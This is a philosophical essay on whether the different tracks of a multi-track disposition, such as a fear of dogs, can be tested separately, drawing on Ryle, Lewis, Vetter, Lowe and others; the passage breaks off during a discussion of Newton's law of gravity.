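# Whether the tracks of a disposition can be tested separately

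## Dispositions, tracks and three ways of being separate

To have a disposition is to be liable to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. Fragility and solubility are dispositions, and on many accounts beliefs, virtues and fears are too. Some dispositions show in only one way, but others, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle stressed in 1949, show in many. Suppose Anna is afraid of dogs. She says so when asked, crosses the road when a dog approaches, feels dread when one barks behind a gate, and spots the dogs in a crowded park before her friends do. An investigator could give Anna a questionnaire, follow her through the park, record her heart rate, or time how fast she picks out a dog in a photograph. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these would be four tests of one thing or tests of four things, and the answer affects how much an investigator can learn about Anna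 from any one test.

A disposition's *stimulus* is the circumstance that triggers it, and its *manifestation* is the response it produces when triggered. For a fragile glass, a blow is the stimulus and breaking is the manifestation. An object can have a disposition and never manifest it. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and Anna would still be afraid of dogs if she spent the rest of her life on an island without any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls a difference in dispositions mysterious, because it can lie entirely in what objects would do rather than in anything they ever do.

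Looking at what produces the response removes part of the mystery. When a glass breaks, the cause is the blow together with some property of the glass, such as the way its atoms bond. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) calls a property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response the *causal basis* of the disposition, and adds that different fragile things may have different bases. In Anna's case the basis is presumably some state of her brain, perhaps the result of a bite in childhood. We can know that she is afraid without knowing what that state is.

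A *track* is one of the pairs of stimulus and manifestation through which a disposition shows. Ordinary names for dispositions do not specify their tracks. Philosophers who want to analyse a disposition usually begin by rewriting its name to include a stimulus and a manifestation, so that "fragile" becomes "disposed to break when struck". Rewriting "afraid of dogs" produces several pairs, including crossing the road when a dog approaches and saying "yes" when asked "Do dogs frighten you?"

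### The simple conditional analysis and its failures

It is natural to think that each such pair amounts to an "if" statement. Rudolf Carnap tried this in the 1930s with the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, point out the trouble: an iron pot that never comes under stress would then count as just as fragile as a porcelain vase. Later philosophers therefore turned to counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen if the stimulus occurred. The result is the *simple conditional analysis*:

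> *x* is fragile if and only if *x* would break if struck.

The general form replaces breaking with any manifestation and striking with any stimulus. Lewis called it "Simple indeed – but false", and most of the dissatisfaction with it comes from three kinds of case.

A *mask* stops a disposition from manifesting without removing the disposition. For example, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it would not break if struck.

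With a *fink*, the stimulus adds or removes the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is true, but the untouched wire is dead and so lacks the disposition. If the device instead makes a live wire go dead when touched, the wire has the disposition but the conditional is false.

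A *mimic* produces the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, which he credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart, so the dish would end up broken if struck.

Friend and Kimpton-Nye put these cases into equations, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the ordinary case, breaking = fragile × struck, so a thing breaks only if both are 1. A mask adds a factor that can make the product 0. For a poison with an antidote, harm = poisonous × ingested × (1 − antidote), so someone who takes the antidote comes to no harm, although the substance is as poisonous as before. Martin's device in reverse has two equations, live = 1 − touched and current = live × touched. The current is therefore always 0, although the wire is live whenever nothing touches it. The styrofoam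 dish needs a second route to breaking, through the man within earshot, that works even when "fragile" is 0.

All three have counterparts in Anna's street. Anna's fear is masked when she stands her ground as a dog trots up because her small son is with her and she does not want him to learn the fear. Her fear would be finkish if a hypnotist had left her with a suggestion that removed it whenever a dog came into view, since she would have the fear the rest of the time but never show it. Her neighbour, who crosses the road at every dog because he is allergic, mimics a fear he does not have. Someone who observed only their behaviour would be wrong in all three cases. Asking about feelings would help in two of them, since Anna with her son still feels dread and the neighbour feels none. It would not help with the hypnotised Anna if the question came while the dog was there, because the suggestion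 would already have removed her fear.

Not everyone thinks that such cases refute the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. It is instead disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and the matching conditional for that disposition is true. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, declines to prejudge whether Martin's wire is a counterexample, though he thinks the analysis fails for other reasons. Lewis suspected that the disagreement, at least about masks, might be only book-keeping. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, thinks more is at stake. The list of things that could interfere has no end, and a mask need not block a response outright. Bubble wrap may only make breaking less likely, or leave a glass cracked instead of shattered. If the laws of nature leave anything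 to chance, no description of the circumstances, however detailed, will rule out every case in which the disposition is present but the response does not occur.

This seems right for a fear. Nobody expects Anna to cross the road every time, and a dog on a short lead may only make her slow down. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman allow for such variation by proposing that a thing is disposed to respond in a kind of situation if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific situations of that kind. As the encyclopedia notes, proportions are hard to make sense of when there are infinitely many possible situations. An investigator has a similar but smaller difficulty, since she must choose a handful of encounters and hope that they are typical.

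### Four tracks, and the double role of speech

The *behavioural track* covers what Anna does, such as crossing the road or turning down an invitation to a house with a terrier. The *affective track* covers what she feels, including the dread and the racing heart that goes with it. The *perceptual track* covers what she notices and how things look to her. It includes spotting dogs first, and may include subtler effects. Taffou and Viaud-Delmon (2014), in *Cynophobic Fear Adaptively Extends Peri-Personal Space*, studied the zone immediately around the body, which matters for reaching things and for self-protection. They expected unreasonable fear to enlarge this zone when the feared object is present, and concluded that fear of dogs does so. A person would be unlikely to mention such an effect in an interview, because she would have no reason to know about it.

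The remaining track, the *verbal track*, is what Anna says, and it is harder to classify. Speaking is something people do, so it can be counted as behaviour. When Anna shouts at an owner to call his dog off, she is avoiding the dog, much as she would by stepping back. Her shout describes nothing, so it cannot be false. But when she ticks "I avoid parks where dogs run loose" on a questionnaire, she makes a claim about her own behavioural track, which anyone who followed her for a month could check. This is *self-report*, what someone says about her own values, feelings or conduct. A single sentence can be both avoidance and self-report. When Anna says "I'm terrified of dogs" on a friend's doorstep, she may be trying to get the dog shut in the kitchen and also accurately describing how she feels.

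A mismatch between what Anna says and what she does means different things depending on whether her words are a manifestation of her fear or a report of it. Suppose she says she is over her fear of dogs but still crosses the road to avoid them. If her words are one manifestation among others, her fear now shows on some tracks but not on the verbal one. If they are a report, she is mistaken or lying, and the fear may be unchanged. The verbal track also has a different stimulus from the others. A question triggers it, even with no dog nearby, so Anna answers in a calm room about a state that shows mostly on the street.

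### Three senses of "separable"

To say that tracks are separate may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Tracks are *separable in identity* when they are distinct properties that people have grouped under one name. On this view, "fear of dogs" is like "good at sport" in that it covers a tendency to avoid, a tendency to feel dread and so on, with no further property behind them. The opposing view is that Anna has one property that shows itself in several ways. It is not obvious how to decide between these views. *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Barbara Vetter, faults her for leaving out the crucial question of under what conditions two apparently unrelated dispositions belong to the same disposition.

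A shared causal basis looks like a promising answer. *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* defends a view close to it, on which an object with a disposition of many tracks always has some property that helps to cause all the manifestations. But a shared basis does not seem to be enough for there to be only one disposition. Metals conduct heat and they conduct electricity. These look like two dispositions, since the stimulus is a difference of temperature in one case and a voltage in the other, and in metals free electrons do most of the work in both. DoITPoMS's *Thermal conduction metals*, a teaching page on materials, gives the law that links them:

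> κ / σ = *LT*

Here κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity, *T* the temperature, and *L* a constant of about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ WΩK⁻². At a given temperature, a metal that conducts electricity twice as well as another also conducts heat about twice as well. A philosopher who identifies every disposition with its causal basis, as David Armstrong did, has to say that these are one disposition. Most people would rather say that there are two and that they vary together.

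Tracks are *separable in cause* when one can change or disappear while the others stay. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) uses a similar test in psychology, counting two parts of a mental process as separate modules if each can be changed without changing the other. As evidence, he asks for two factors, one that influences part A but not B and another that influences B but not A. For Anna, these might be a month of practice at walking past dogs, which ends the crossing but not the dread, and a drug that dulls the dread but leaves her crossing from habit.

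Both halves of the test matter. If practice changed the crossing alone, but every treatment that removed the dread also stopped the crossing, we would naturally conclude that dread drives avoidance. Avoidance would then be separable from dread in one direction only. The investigator must also make sure that she has changed a track rather than masked it. Anna does not cross the road when her son is beside her, but her tendency to cross is unaltered, and she will cross again when she walks alone.

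The measures can mislead too, because a single score may mix two processes. Suppose that Anna says "dog" for 95 per cent of photographs that contain a dog (hits) and 40 per cent of those that don't (false alarms), while a friend does so for 80 per cent and 10 per cent. Signal detection theory, one of Sternberg's examples, uses both rates to separate how well someone discriminates from how readily she says "yes". The usual index of discrimination converts each rate to units of the normal curve and subtracts the false alarms from the hits. It comes to about 1.9 for Anna and 2.1 for the friend. Anna is therefore no better at seeing dogs, but she says "dog" more readily, which may well be an effect of fear, though a different one from seeing dogs better.

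Tracks are *separable in statistics* when scores on one do not predict scores on another. This is a property of a set of scores, usually from many people, and it can hold for a group even when the tracks are tightly linked within each member. Suppose the number of times a person crosses the road in a day depends on her dread and on how often the street allows it. Anna has a dread of 8 on some scale but can cross only a quarter of the time, and she crosses twice. Ben has a dread of 2, can always cross, and also crosses twice. In a group of people like these two, dread would not predict crossing, although more dread would mean more crossing in each of them.

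Tracks can also be separable in cause but not in statistics. If childhood bites leave people both full of dread and quick to notice dogs, the two scores will rise and fall together across a population, but a therapist might still be able to relieve the dread without changing the noticing. Separability in cause also doesn't settle whether the tracks belong to a single disposition. After her month of practice, Anna walks calmly past every dog but still dreads each one. Most people would say that she has the same fear of dogs as before and has learned to manage it. Someone who thinks the fear was only ever a bundle of tracks would say that she has lost one of them, and the experiment is compatible with both descriptions.

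These distinctions leave open what evidence about one track can show about the others. An investigator rarely observes all four tracks. She may have only a completed questionnaire, or a film of someone walking down a street. If Anna writes that dogs do not bother her, can the investigator infer that Anna will not cross the road? If Anna does not cross, can the investigator infer that she feels no dread? A correlation between the tracks would support a prediction about people in general, though perhaps a poor one about Anna. To know how treating one track would affect the others, the investigator would need to know how the tracks cause one another or what causes them all. Even if the fear is a single property, a mask may be hiding it on the one track she has filmed.

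## Ryle's account of dispositions with many kinds of exercise

Talk of a disposition's tracks began with Ryle's attack on the Cartesian picture of the mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle observes that teachers, magistrates, novelists and non-commissioned officers already know how to judge people's characters and motives, and how to correct their own misjudgements (p. 7). He thought philosophers who followed Descartes had misdescribed these judgements by taking words like "vain" and "believes" to stand for private inner events that only one person can observe. He called this view the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. On his own account, most of these words stand for dispositions, which we find out about by seeing what someone does and says in varied circumstances.

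### One kind of exercise or many

Ryle calls some dispositions "single-track dispositions" because their *exercises*, the episodes in which they show themselves, are nearly uniform (p. 43). To be brittle is to be likely to fly into fragments when struck. To be a pipe-smoker is to be likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe when not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. Other dispositions have exercises of many kinds. A hard object resists deformation, but it also gives out a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who knocks against it. To spell out what we mean by calling an animal gregarious, we would need an infinite series of "if" statements (p. 44).

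Most of the dispositions that make up a person's intellect and character are of this second sort, and Ryle calls their exercises "indefinitely heterogeneous" (p. 44). His example is the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. To show her particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to describe her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a thousand different situations. Austen could not have described this pride as just the tendency to do one thing in one sort of situation.

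Later in the book Ryle draws the contrast in terms of determinate and determinable words (p. 118). A *determinable* word covers a range of more specific, or *determinate*, ones, as "coloured" covers "red" and "blue". "Cigarette-smoker" is determinate, since it leads us to expect roughly one sort of action, while "greedy" leads us to expect many. Grammar often marks the difference. For example, we can say that a baker is baking, but we have no verb "grocing" for what a grocer does when he sells sugar, weighs tea or wraps up butter. Ryle thinks that "know" and "believe" are like "grocer" in this respect. He therefore thinks philosophers are mistaken when they look for a special act of believing and conclude that it must happen in private because they never see it.

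It is less clear that dispositions divide neatly into two kinds. Alvarez (2015) notes in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* that William Lyons criticised the distinction in 1973. Alston (1971) gives one reason for doubt in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. A fragile window pane would shatter in a slightly different way for each force, angle and point of impact, so infinitely many "if" statements are true of it, even though "fragile" sounds like the name of a single tendency. The exercises of fragility look uniform only when we describe them coarsely.

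Vanity, too, can look uniform under a coarse description. Ryle says that the vain man, given any opening to make others admire and envy him, takes whatever steps he expects to have that effect (p. 89). Boasting and seeking the company of the eminent both fit this description. But Ryle's longer list (p. 86) includes rosy daydreams, and a sinking feeling when an eminent person forgets the man's name, and neither is a way of winning admiration. So vanity and brittleness do seem to differ, but the difference is one of degree and depends partly on how finely we describe the exercises. Barbara Vetter has since proposed a stricter definition.

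### Believing that the ice is thin

Ryle's fullest example of a belief is a man's belief that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin (pp. 134–135). The man says so without hesitation, agrees with others who say so, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, dwell on possible disasters and warn other skaters. Ryle says these things "hang together on a common propositional hook", because the words "thin ice" would appear in the description of each.

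The "propositional hook" is the closest *The Concept of Mind* comes to explaining why such different responses belong to one belief. It groups them by what they are about and leaves open whether they share a cause. But it is not much help to an observer, because a man who keeps to the edge of the pond to be near his friends makes the same movements as one who stays there because of thin ice. The observer has to decide which man she is watching before she can use "thin ice" to describe what he is doing.

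Ryle describes a second skater, whose words and conduct conflict (p. 45). He may keep saying that the ice will hold, but his qualms show if he stays near the bank, will not let his children skate in the middle, keeps glancing at the life-belts or cannot stop wondering what he would do if the ice gave way. Ryle adds that the man may be saying this to himself as well as to others, so he need not be lying. Eric Schwitzgebel has revived Ryle's approach to belief with cases of this kind in mind.

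Ryle also argues that a belief has no central exercise, such as an inner act of judging, from which the others follow. His example is the belief that the earth is round (pp. 44–45). If someone kept repeating "the earth is round" to himself with a feeling of confidence, we would be satisfied that he believed it only if we also found him inferring, imagining, saying and doing many other things. If we did find these, we would be satisfied even if we had excellent reason to think that he never repeated the sentence at all.

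As Longworth (2025) explains in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, the earlier Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson held a rival view, that to know a fact is to have a capacity for one kind of conscious act, which he called apprehending. Ryle wrote in this way for years, and as late as 1945 he agreed that an intelligent reasoner "is knowing" rules of inference while he reasons. Longworth is not convinced by the reasons Ryle gave in 1949 for changing his mind. He is criticising Ryle's view of knowledge, but Ryle's argument about the round earth has a similar weakness. Repeating a sentence is a crude candidate for a central act of judgement, so a follower of Cook Wilson could agree that belief doesn't require it and still maintain that belief requires some less verbal act.

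### Inference tickets and hidden states

Ryle compares a scientific law to a season ticket, calling it an "inference-ticket" that entitles its holder to move from some statements of fact to others (p. 121). A statement about a disposition allows us to make the same kind of inference about a particular thing or person. If we know that John Doe knows French, and learn that he has read a telegram in French, we may conclude that he made sense of it (p. 125). We can also use such a statement to explain what he has done and to work out how to change what he will do.

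Ryle says we would not take back "John Doe knows French" on finding that he failed to respond when asleep, drunk or in a panic. We expect only that he will ordinarily cope with most ordinary tasks (pp. 123–124). This makes Ryle's account of the statement less vulnerable to masks than the simple conditional analysis, which allows no exceptions. Ryle is less careful about sugar. He says a soluble lump would dissolve in any water, wherever and whenever someone dropped it in (p. 123). As Alvarez points out, masks and finks later undermined this kind of claim.

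On Ryle's view, a dispositional statement does not report anything hidden. To possess a dispositional property, he writes, "is not to be in a particular state" (p. 43). He considers the objection that some process inside John Doe must make such a statement true of him and support our inferences from it. Ryle replies that we often know that a person knows French without having discovered any such process (pp. 124–125). If we did discover one, its only use would be to entitle us to predictions that we already make successfully. Those who believe in the process have inferred it from the success of these predictions, so by their own standard they need something further to support that inference.

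This draws on a comparison in the book's first chapter, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. Ryle calls this a *category-mistake*, since the University is just the way everything the visitor has seen is organised. On Ryle's view, someone would be making the same mistake if they watched Anna cross the road, heard her say that dogs frighten her, and then asked to be shown the fear.

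David Armstrong disagreed, claiming in a 1968 passage that Alvarez quotes that to speak of a dispositional property entails that the object is in some non-dispositional state, which is responsible for its behaviour. On this view, to call a glass fragile is already to say that it has what was earlier called a causal basis. Alvarez doubts the entailment because philosophers disagree about whether every disposition has a basis, which she takes as a sign that talk of dispositions is not implicitly talk of bases. She allows that dispositions may still have bases.

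Alston separates the question of what we mean when we say that someone has a disposition from the question of what having it consists in. Ryle ran the two together. At an early stage of physics, people might have understood an electric current only as whatever passes through a wire connected in a certain way and gives a shock to a finger, but the current could still have been a stream of particles. Similarly, if I believe that a plane leaves for Paris at 11.30, many "if" statements are true of me. If I wanted above all to go to Paris, and thought this plane the only way there, I would try to board it. If I wanted above all to stop planes from going to Paris, and thought a bomb would do it, I would try to plant one. Perhaps "believes" means only that such statements are true of me. Something in me could still account for all of them, and Alston thinks it misguided to suppose that I acquired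 a separate new state for each one.

Ryle's argument about rails seems to show that we can use the ticket without knowing about any hidden state, which is compatible with there being one. Daniel Dennett's comparison with a bank balance, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, illustrates both points. A bank statement expresses the bank's multi-track disposition to honour commitments up to a certain amount, charge at a certain rate and pay out notes from its machines. How the bank keeps track of all this is a "wires and pulleys" question for technicians, which has an answer even though customers can ignore it.

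The dispute makes less difference to an investigator than one might expect. Suppose Armstrong is right and some state of Anna's brain produces her fear. To identify that state, the investigator would have to look for one that occurs with the crossing, the dread and the rest, so she would need evidence from several tracks before she could detect the fear from a scan.

### The man who took the government job

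To show how we settle disputes about motives, Ryle considers a man who gives up a well-paid post in wartime for a relatively humble government job (p. 92). The man may have done it from patriotism or to escape military service. We might begin by asking him, but on this sort of matter what he tells us, or tells himself, "would very likely not be frank". We then consider his words, actions and embarrassments on this and other occasions, without pressing him to recall the pangs he felt while deciding. This evidence may fit the hypothesis that he is physically timid and dislikes regimentation, or the hypothesis that he cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war.

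Neither the man's answer nor his action would settle the matter alone. A patriot and a man avoiding the army would both take the job, and the second would very probably claim patriotism too. An observation helps only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. If the man blushes whenever a friend in uniform asks about his work, that is some evidence that he was avoiding the army, although a patriot who knows how things look might blush too. If the government then ended the exemption for his post and he promptly found a better-paid one that was still exempt, that would be much harder to reconcile with patriotism. Ryle describes a similar "crucial" test for a suspected hypocrite, which is to see how he would act if told that his cause required half his fortune or his life (p. 173), but he admits that we often cannot carry out such a test. The man may also have had both motives,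 a possibility that Ryle's choice between two hypotheses leaves out.

Ryle thinks limited evidence can establish a disposition with many kinds of exercise. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, no single sign shows whether it was luck or skill, but a "modest assemblage" of different performances usually does (pp. 45–46). We look at his later shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. One correct answer does not show that a boy can do long division, but twenty would if the problems were varied and new to him, and a teacher who also watched his working would be satisfied sooner (p. 171). Variety matters as well as number, because the man in the government job could make the same false claim in twenty questionnaires about patriotism.

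Motives are harder to test than skills, because the subject must not recognise the test. A conceited man who knew that someone was examining his conceit might behave modestly out of conceit (p. 171). The boy doing long division cannot similarly mislead his teacher, because he cannot fake a run of correct answers.

Ryle still calls spontaneous, unprepared talk our "primary source" of information about people (p. 181). He also thinks talk about moods differs from talk about motives. Saying "I feel depressed" in a depressed voice is one of the things depression inclines people to do, not a report of what an investigation found. Ryle calls it "a piece of conversational moping" (p. 102). We may ask whether the speaker is sincere, but not whether he investigated carefully enough. Ryle considers such a remark the first and best index of a mood (p. 103).

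A mood also affects almost everything a person does while it lasts, so his work, talk, appetite or daydreams "may serve as a barometer for all the others" (p. 99). Motives are different, because a person can be ambitious, loyal to his party and interested in insects at once, and may show only one of these on a given afternoon. On Ryle's account, then, how much we can learn from one track depends on the kind of disposition. This implies that from a single frank remark we could learn a good deal about whether the man in the government job is gloomy, but very little about why he took the job.

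The motive test has a gap, however. It uses the man's general character to explain one decision, which Ryle thought legitimate because he took a motive to be a disposition. For him, saying that someone boasted from vanity means that the boast fits a general truth about how that person behaves (p. 89). Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1957 that a person can act from vanity once without being vain. B. T. Wilkins defended Ryle by arguing that such general truths do not imply that the person often acts vainly. Alvarez answers that this misses the point, since someone who boasts from vanity once may have no disposition to vanity at all.

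Alan White traced the error to a category-mistake of Ryle's own. To ask for someone's motive is to ask for a certain kind of explanation, not for something in their character, such as a trait or a mood. Alvarez illustrates the difference with a man who joins a tennis club. If we say that he joined because he is very ambitious, we attribute a trait to him. But if we say only that his motive was ambition, we mean that he joined to get ahead, and he may never have done such a thing before.

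The objection seems correct, and it limits what Ryle's method can show. Checking for fit may establish that the man is generally patriotic, but patriotic people sometimes act out of character, and he may have taken this job because he was frightened. Likewise, even if we could prove that he took the job out of fear, we would not have shown that he is a coward.

### Whether feelings count as exercises

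Ryle's lists of exercises include daydreams and silent remarks as well as public acts, although readers have often taken him for a behaviourist and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he expected them to. It is less clear whether he counts feelings as exercises. By "feelings" he means the thrills, pangs, qualms and sinkings that come and go in seconds (pp. 83–84, 100). He says that we expect the vain man to have some of these (p. 86), and that to believe the ice is thin is, among other things, to be prone "to have certain feelings" (p. 135). But he also says that feelings are "not among the possible exercises" of motives (p. 106).

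His reason is that people intentionally do the things that exercise a motive, and nobody has a twinge intentionally. He holds that feelings are signs of *agitations*, such as anxiety or embarrassment, much as stomach-aches are signs of indigestion. An agitation arises when an inclination meets an obstacle, which may be a fact about the world or another inclination (p. 93). The vain man feels nothing special while he boasts, but he feels a pang when someone thwarts him. Ryle adds that if an interest in symbolic logic consisted of feelings, a student with a very strong interest would have feelings too acute for him to attend to the logic (p. 88).

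Ryle gives feelings little weight as evidence for a similar reason. The hearts of sentimental patriots sink when they hear their country is in danger, but their appetites and routines stay the same. Their bosoms swell at a march-past, though "they avoid marching themselves" (p. 92). Theatregoers also have real pangs over events they know to be invented.

Ryle lists shuddering among the things that someone who believes the ice is thin is prone to do, but on page 106 he puts it with feelings, as something that happens to us when we are prevented from acting as we want. By that standard, the shudder is a sign that the belief has got in the way of something the man wants, such as skating across the pond, and not an exercise of the belief. A man with no wish to skate, and no one on the ice to worry about, might hold the same belief without shuddering. If this is right, we can infer little from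 the absence of a feeling about whether someone has a belief or a motive, unless we know that something he wanted was at stake.

Alston also objects that, because Ryle wanted to explain mental life without private inner events, it is not clear that he can let dispositions show themselves in feelings, if feelings are private events. Alston concludes that Ryle's account of moods keeps its point only if the episodes it mentions are public. That would exclude the dread that Anna feels while standing perfectly still. This exclusion seems wrong, because a person who dreads every dog but never shows it surely has a fear of dogs. It is easier to drop the requirement that a disposition show itself only in public, or only in things done on purpose. Ryle's own scheme allows this, since he recognises standing liabilities to agitation, such as being embarrassed by praise, and treats them as dispositions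 just as he does motives (p. 95). A fear of dogs is more like these liabilities than like vanity, and a pang is better evidence of such a liability than of patriotism.

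## Whether a multi-track disposition is one property or several

Ryle thought that brittleness has a single track because brittle things all respond by flying into fragments. Barbara Vetter counts tracks differently. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, calls a disposition multi-track if no single "if" statement characterises it adequately, and by this test even fragility has infinitely many tracks. She requires at least two things of a statement of the form "if S happened to *x*, *x* would respond with M":

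1. The statement is true, masks and finks aside, of everything that has the disposition.
2. Whenever something manifests the disposition, it responds with M, and S has happened to it at or before that time.

Such a statement for fragility cannot name just one stimulus. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls, when a soprano sings to it or when something presses on it for a long time. An old wooden chair may split when someone carries it into a room at a different temperature. Every fragile thing would probably break if someone hit it with a hammer. But a statement that mentioned only hammer blows would imply that a glass does not manifest its fragility when a soprano breaks it, which is absurd.

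We could instead list all the stimuli and say that a thing is "stressed" when anything on the list happens to it. "It would break if stressed" covers all the breakings, but it is false of many fragile things. On Lewis's standard semantics, a counterfactual is true if the response occurs in *all* the closest possible situations in which the stimulus occurs. Imagine a vase whose owner never lets anyone knock it but often carries it from a warm room to a cool one. The closest situations in which the vase is "stressed" include some in which it only changes rooms, and it survives those. As Vetter points out, the owner may be careful about knocks because she knows that a knock would break it. This is not a case of masking, because a mask interferes after the right stimulus has occurred, and here that stimulus has not occurred.

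Vetter's argument needs a further condition, that the statement be false of things without the disposition. The statement "it would break if something happened to it that was enough to break it" seems to meet both of her existing conditions, but it is also true of an anvil, which is not fragile. I doubt that anyone who wanted to characterise fragility would object to the further condition.

### Infinitely many tracks

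Philosophers often avoid these difficulties by discussing "the disposition to break if struck", which mentions only one stimulus. Vetter argues that this disposition has infinitely many tracks too, because blows come in degrees. She imagines a vase called Ming that breaks if struck with a force of 5 newtons or more. "Ming would break if struck" is false if the closest situations include a tap of 2 newtons.

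It might seem that we only need to add a minimum force. But other vases are fragile too. Meissen breaks at 1 newton, and Amphora is a little sturdier than Ming, so let us say that it breaks at 8. Suppose that we are counting a vase as fragile if it breaks at 10 newtons or less. No minimum works for all three:

| "It would break if struck with at least …" | Meissen (breaks at 1 N) | Ming (breaks at 5 N) | Amphora (breaks at 8 N) |
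|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N | false | false | false |
| 5 N | true, but omits breakings below 5 N | true | false |
| 10 N | true, but omits breakings below 10 N | true, but omits breakings below 10 N | true, but omits breakings below 10 N |

Adding a maximum does not help, because any range wide enough to cover all of Meissen's breakings includes taps that don't break Ming. A disposition with one track would have to be something like the disposition to break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons, which nobody mentions outside philosophy. The same goes for any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees. Sugar can sit in more or less water for a longer or shorter time, and a dog can be nearer to Anna or further away.

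The infinite number of tracks is less of a problem for an investigator than it may seem, because all of Ming's tracks follow from its breaking point of 5 newtons. Someone who knew that number would know how Ming responds to every blow. But no single number would let us work out Anna's dread, her crossing and her answers to a questionnaire.

Ryle and Vetter count different things when they call a disposition multi-track. Ryle counts kinds of response, so fragility is single-track for him, because fragile things respond only by breaking. It is multi-track for Vetter, who counts conditionals, because it takes infinitely many to characterize it. They need not disagree about how any glass would behave. Anna's fear is multi-track by either count, but only Ryle's raises the question of whether her words are a guide to her feelings.

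Whether a multi-track disposition is one property or several, we have to be sure that the tracks we are counting belong to one disposition. A substance may harm humans, dogs or birds when they eat it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring from this that "poisonous" is multi-track. In most conversations "poisonous" means poisonous to humans, and in a conversation about birds it would refer to a different disposition.

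### Dispositions as possibilities

Manley and Wasserman had already argued against pairing each disposition with one conditional. Suppose we specify the stimulus precisely, as a drop on Earth from exactly one metre, through air of a given density, onto a surface of a given hardness. A sturdy concrete block might have a weak spot that makes it break in these conditions and almost no others, while a crystal glass might survive them but break in all others. We would still call the glass fragile, but not the block. Manley and Wasserman get both cases right by requiring that a fragile object would break in a suitable proportion of cases. Their account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a single conditional cannot do because it is either true or false.

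Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, points out a case that this proposal gets wrong. A plate might have a 99 per cent chance of breaking however someone drops it. If "it would break" means that it breaks in all the closest situations, then no such conditional is true of the plate, however precisely we describe the drop. The proportion of true conditionals is therefore zero, although the plate is obviously fragile. Vetter instead treats each case as a complete possible course of events, in which the plate either breaks or doesn't. The plate then breaks in about 99 per cent of the cases, as it should.

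In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter goes further and drops the stimulus, holding that a thing is fragile if and only if it can break easily. She notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "fragile" as liable to break and "soluble" as capable of being dissolved, with no mention of a stimulus. A possibility claim requires the response in only *some* situations, whereas a conditional requires it in *all* the closest ones. So one statement can be true of Ming, Meissen and Amphora, since each would break under some modest blow. To deal with masks, she suggests keeping the vase's make-up fixed while varying its surroundings, and giving no special weight to situations in which it is wrapped in styrofoam or stands in front of a bulldozer.

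This seems to be a good account of fragility and irascibility. An irascible person can easily become angry, whether someone shouts at him, disagrees with him or politely asks him to wait. But the account relies on the disposition having one manifestation, and Vetter claims only that manifestations are *in general* more alike than stimuli. In Anna's case, the manifestations are less alike than the stimuli. Crossing the road, feeling dread and spotting a terrier have little in common except that dogs set them off. If we say only what Anna can easily do, we get several possibilities but no explanation of why they belong to one fear.

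### One power or a conjunction of powers

The philosopher E. J. Lowe denied that anything has a multi-track power. (In this debate "power" means much the same as "disposition".) His target was John Heil, who had suggested that an electron's charge might dispose it both to repel other electrons and to attract positrons. Lowe, in *Powers*, asks by what criterion these would be the same power, and whether the charge is itself a power or is something else that gives the electron its powers. He concludes that each power has "only one fundamental manifestation-type". His argument seems to be roughly this:

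1. Powers with different fundamental types of manifestation are different powers.
2. If a power seems to have several manifestations, either they all fall under one fundamental type or they do not.
3. If they do, the power has one track.
4. If they do not, there are several powers.

Heil would reject the first premise. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, quotes Heil's example of a ball whose roundness structures the light that leaves it, lets it roll and makes a dent in clay. Heil takes this to be one disposition with many kinds of manifestation. Lowe could reply that the ball has one property, roundness, which gives it three powers. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "power" rather than about the ball.

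The third premise is more troublesome, because we can find a single description for almost anything. Coulomb's law gives us a good one for the electron. The force between two charges is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. The product is positive for two electrons and negative for an electron and a positron, so repulsion and attraction are two values of one quantity. "Responding to dogs as though they were dangerous" covers everything Anna does and feels, but we can't use it to calculate one response from another. If responding in this way counts as a fundamental type, Lowe can accept everything Ryle said about multi-track dispositions and just call them single-track. If it does not, he needs to explain which types are fundamental.

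Alexander Bird accepts that there are multi-track dispositions but denies that they are fundamental. Tugby (2010) sets out and defends Bird's argument in *Pandispositionalism*. A fundamental property cannot be broken down into simpler ones, but saying that something has a multi-track disposition is equivalent to saying that it has several single-track ones. The single-track ones are therefore closer to being fundamental, even in Ryle's example of knowing French.

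Tugby illustrates the equivalence with mass. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies:

> *F* = *GM*₁*M*₂ / *r*²

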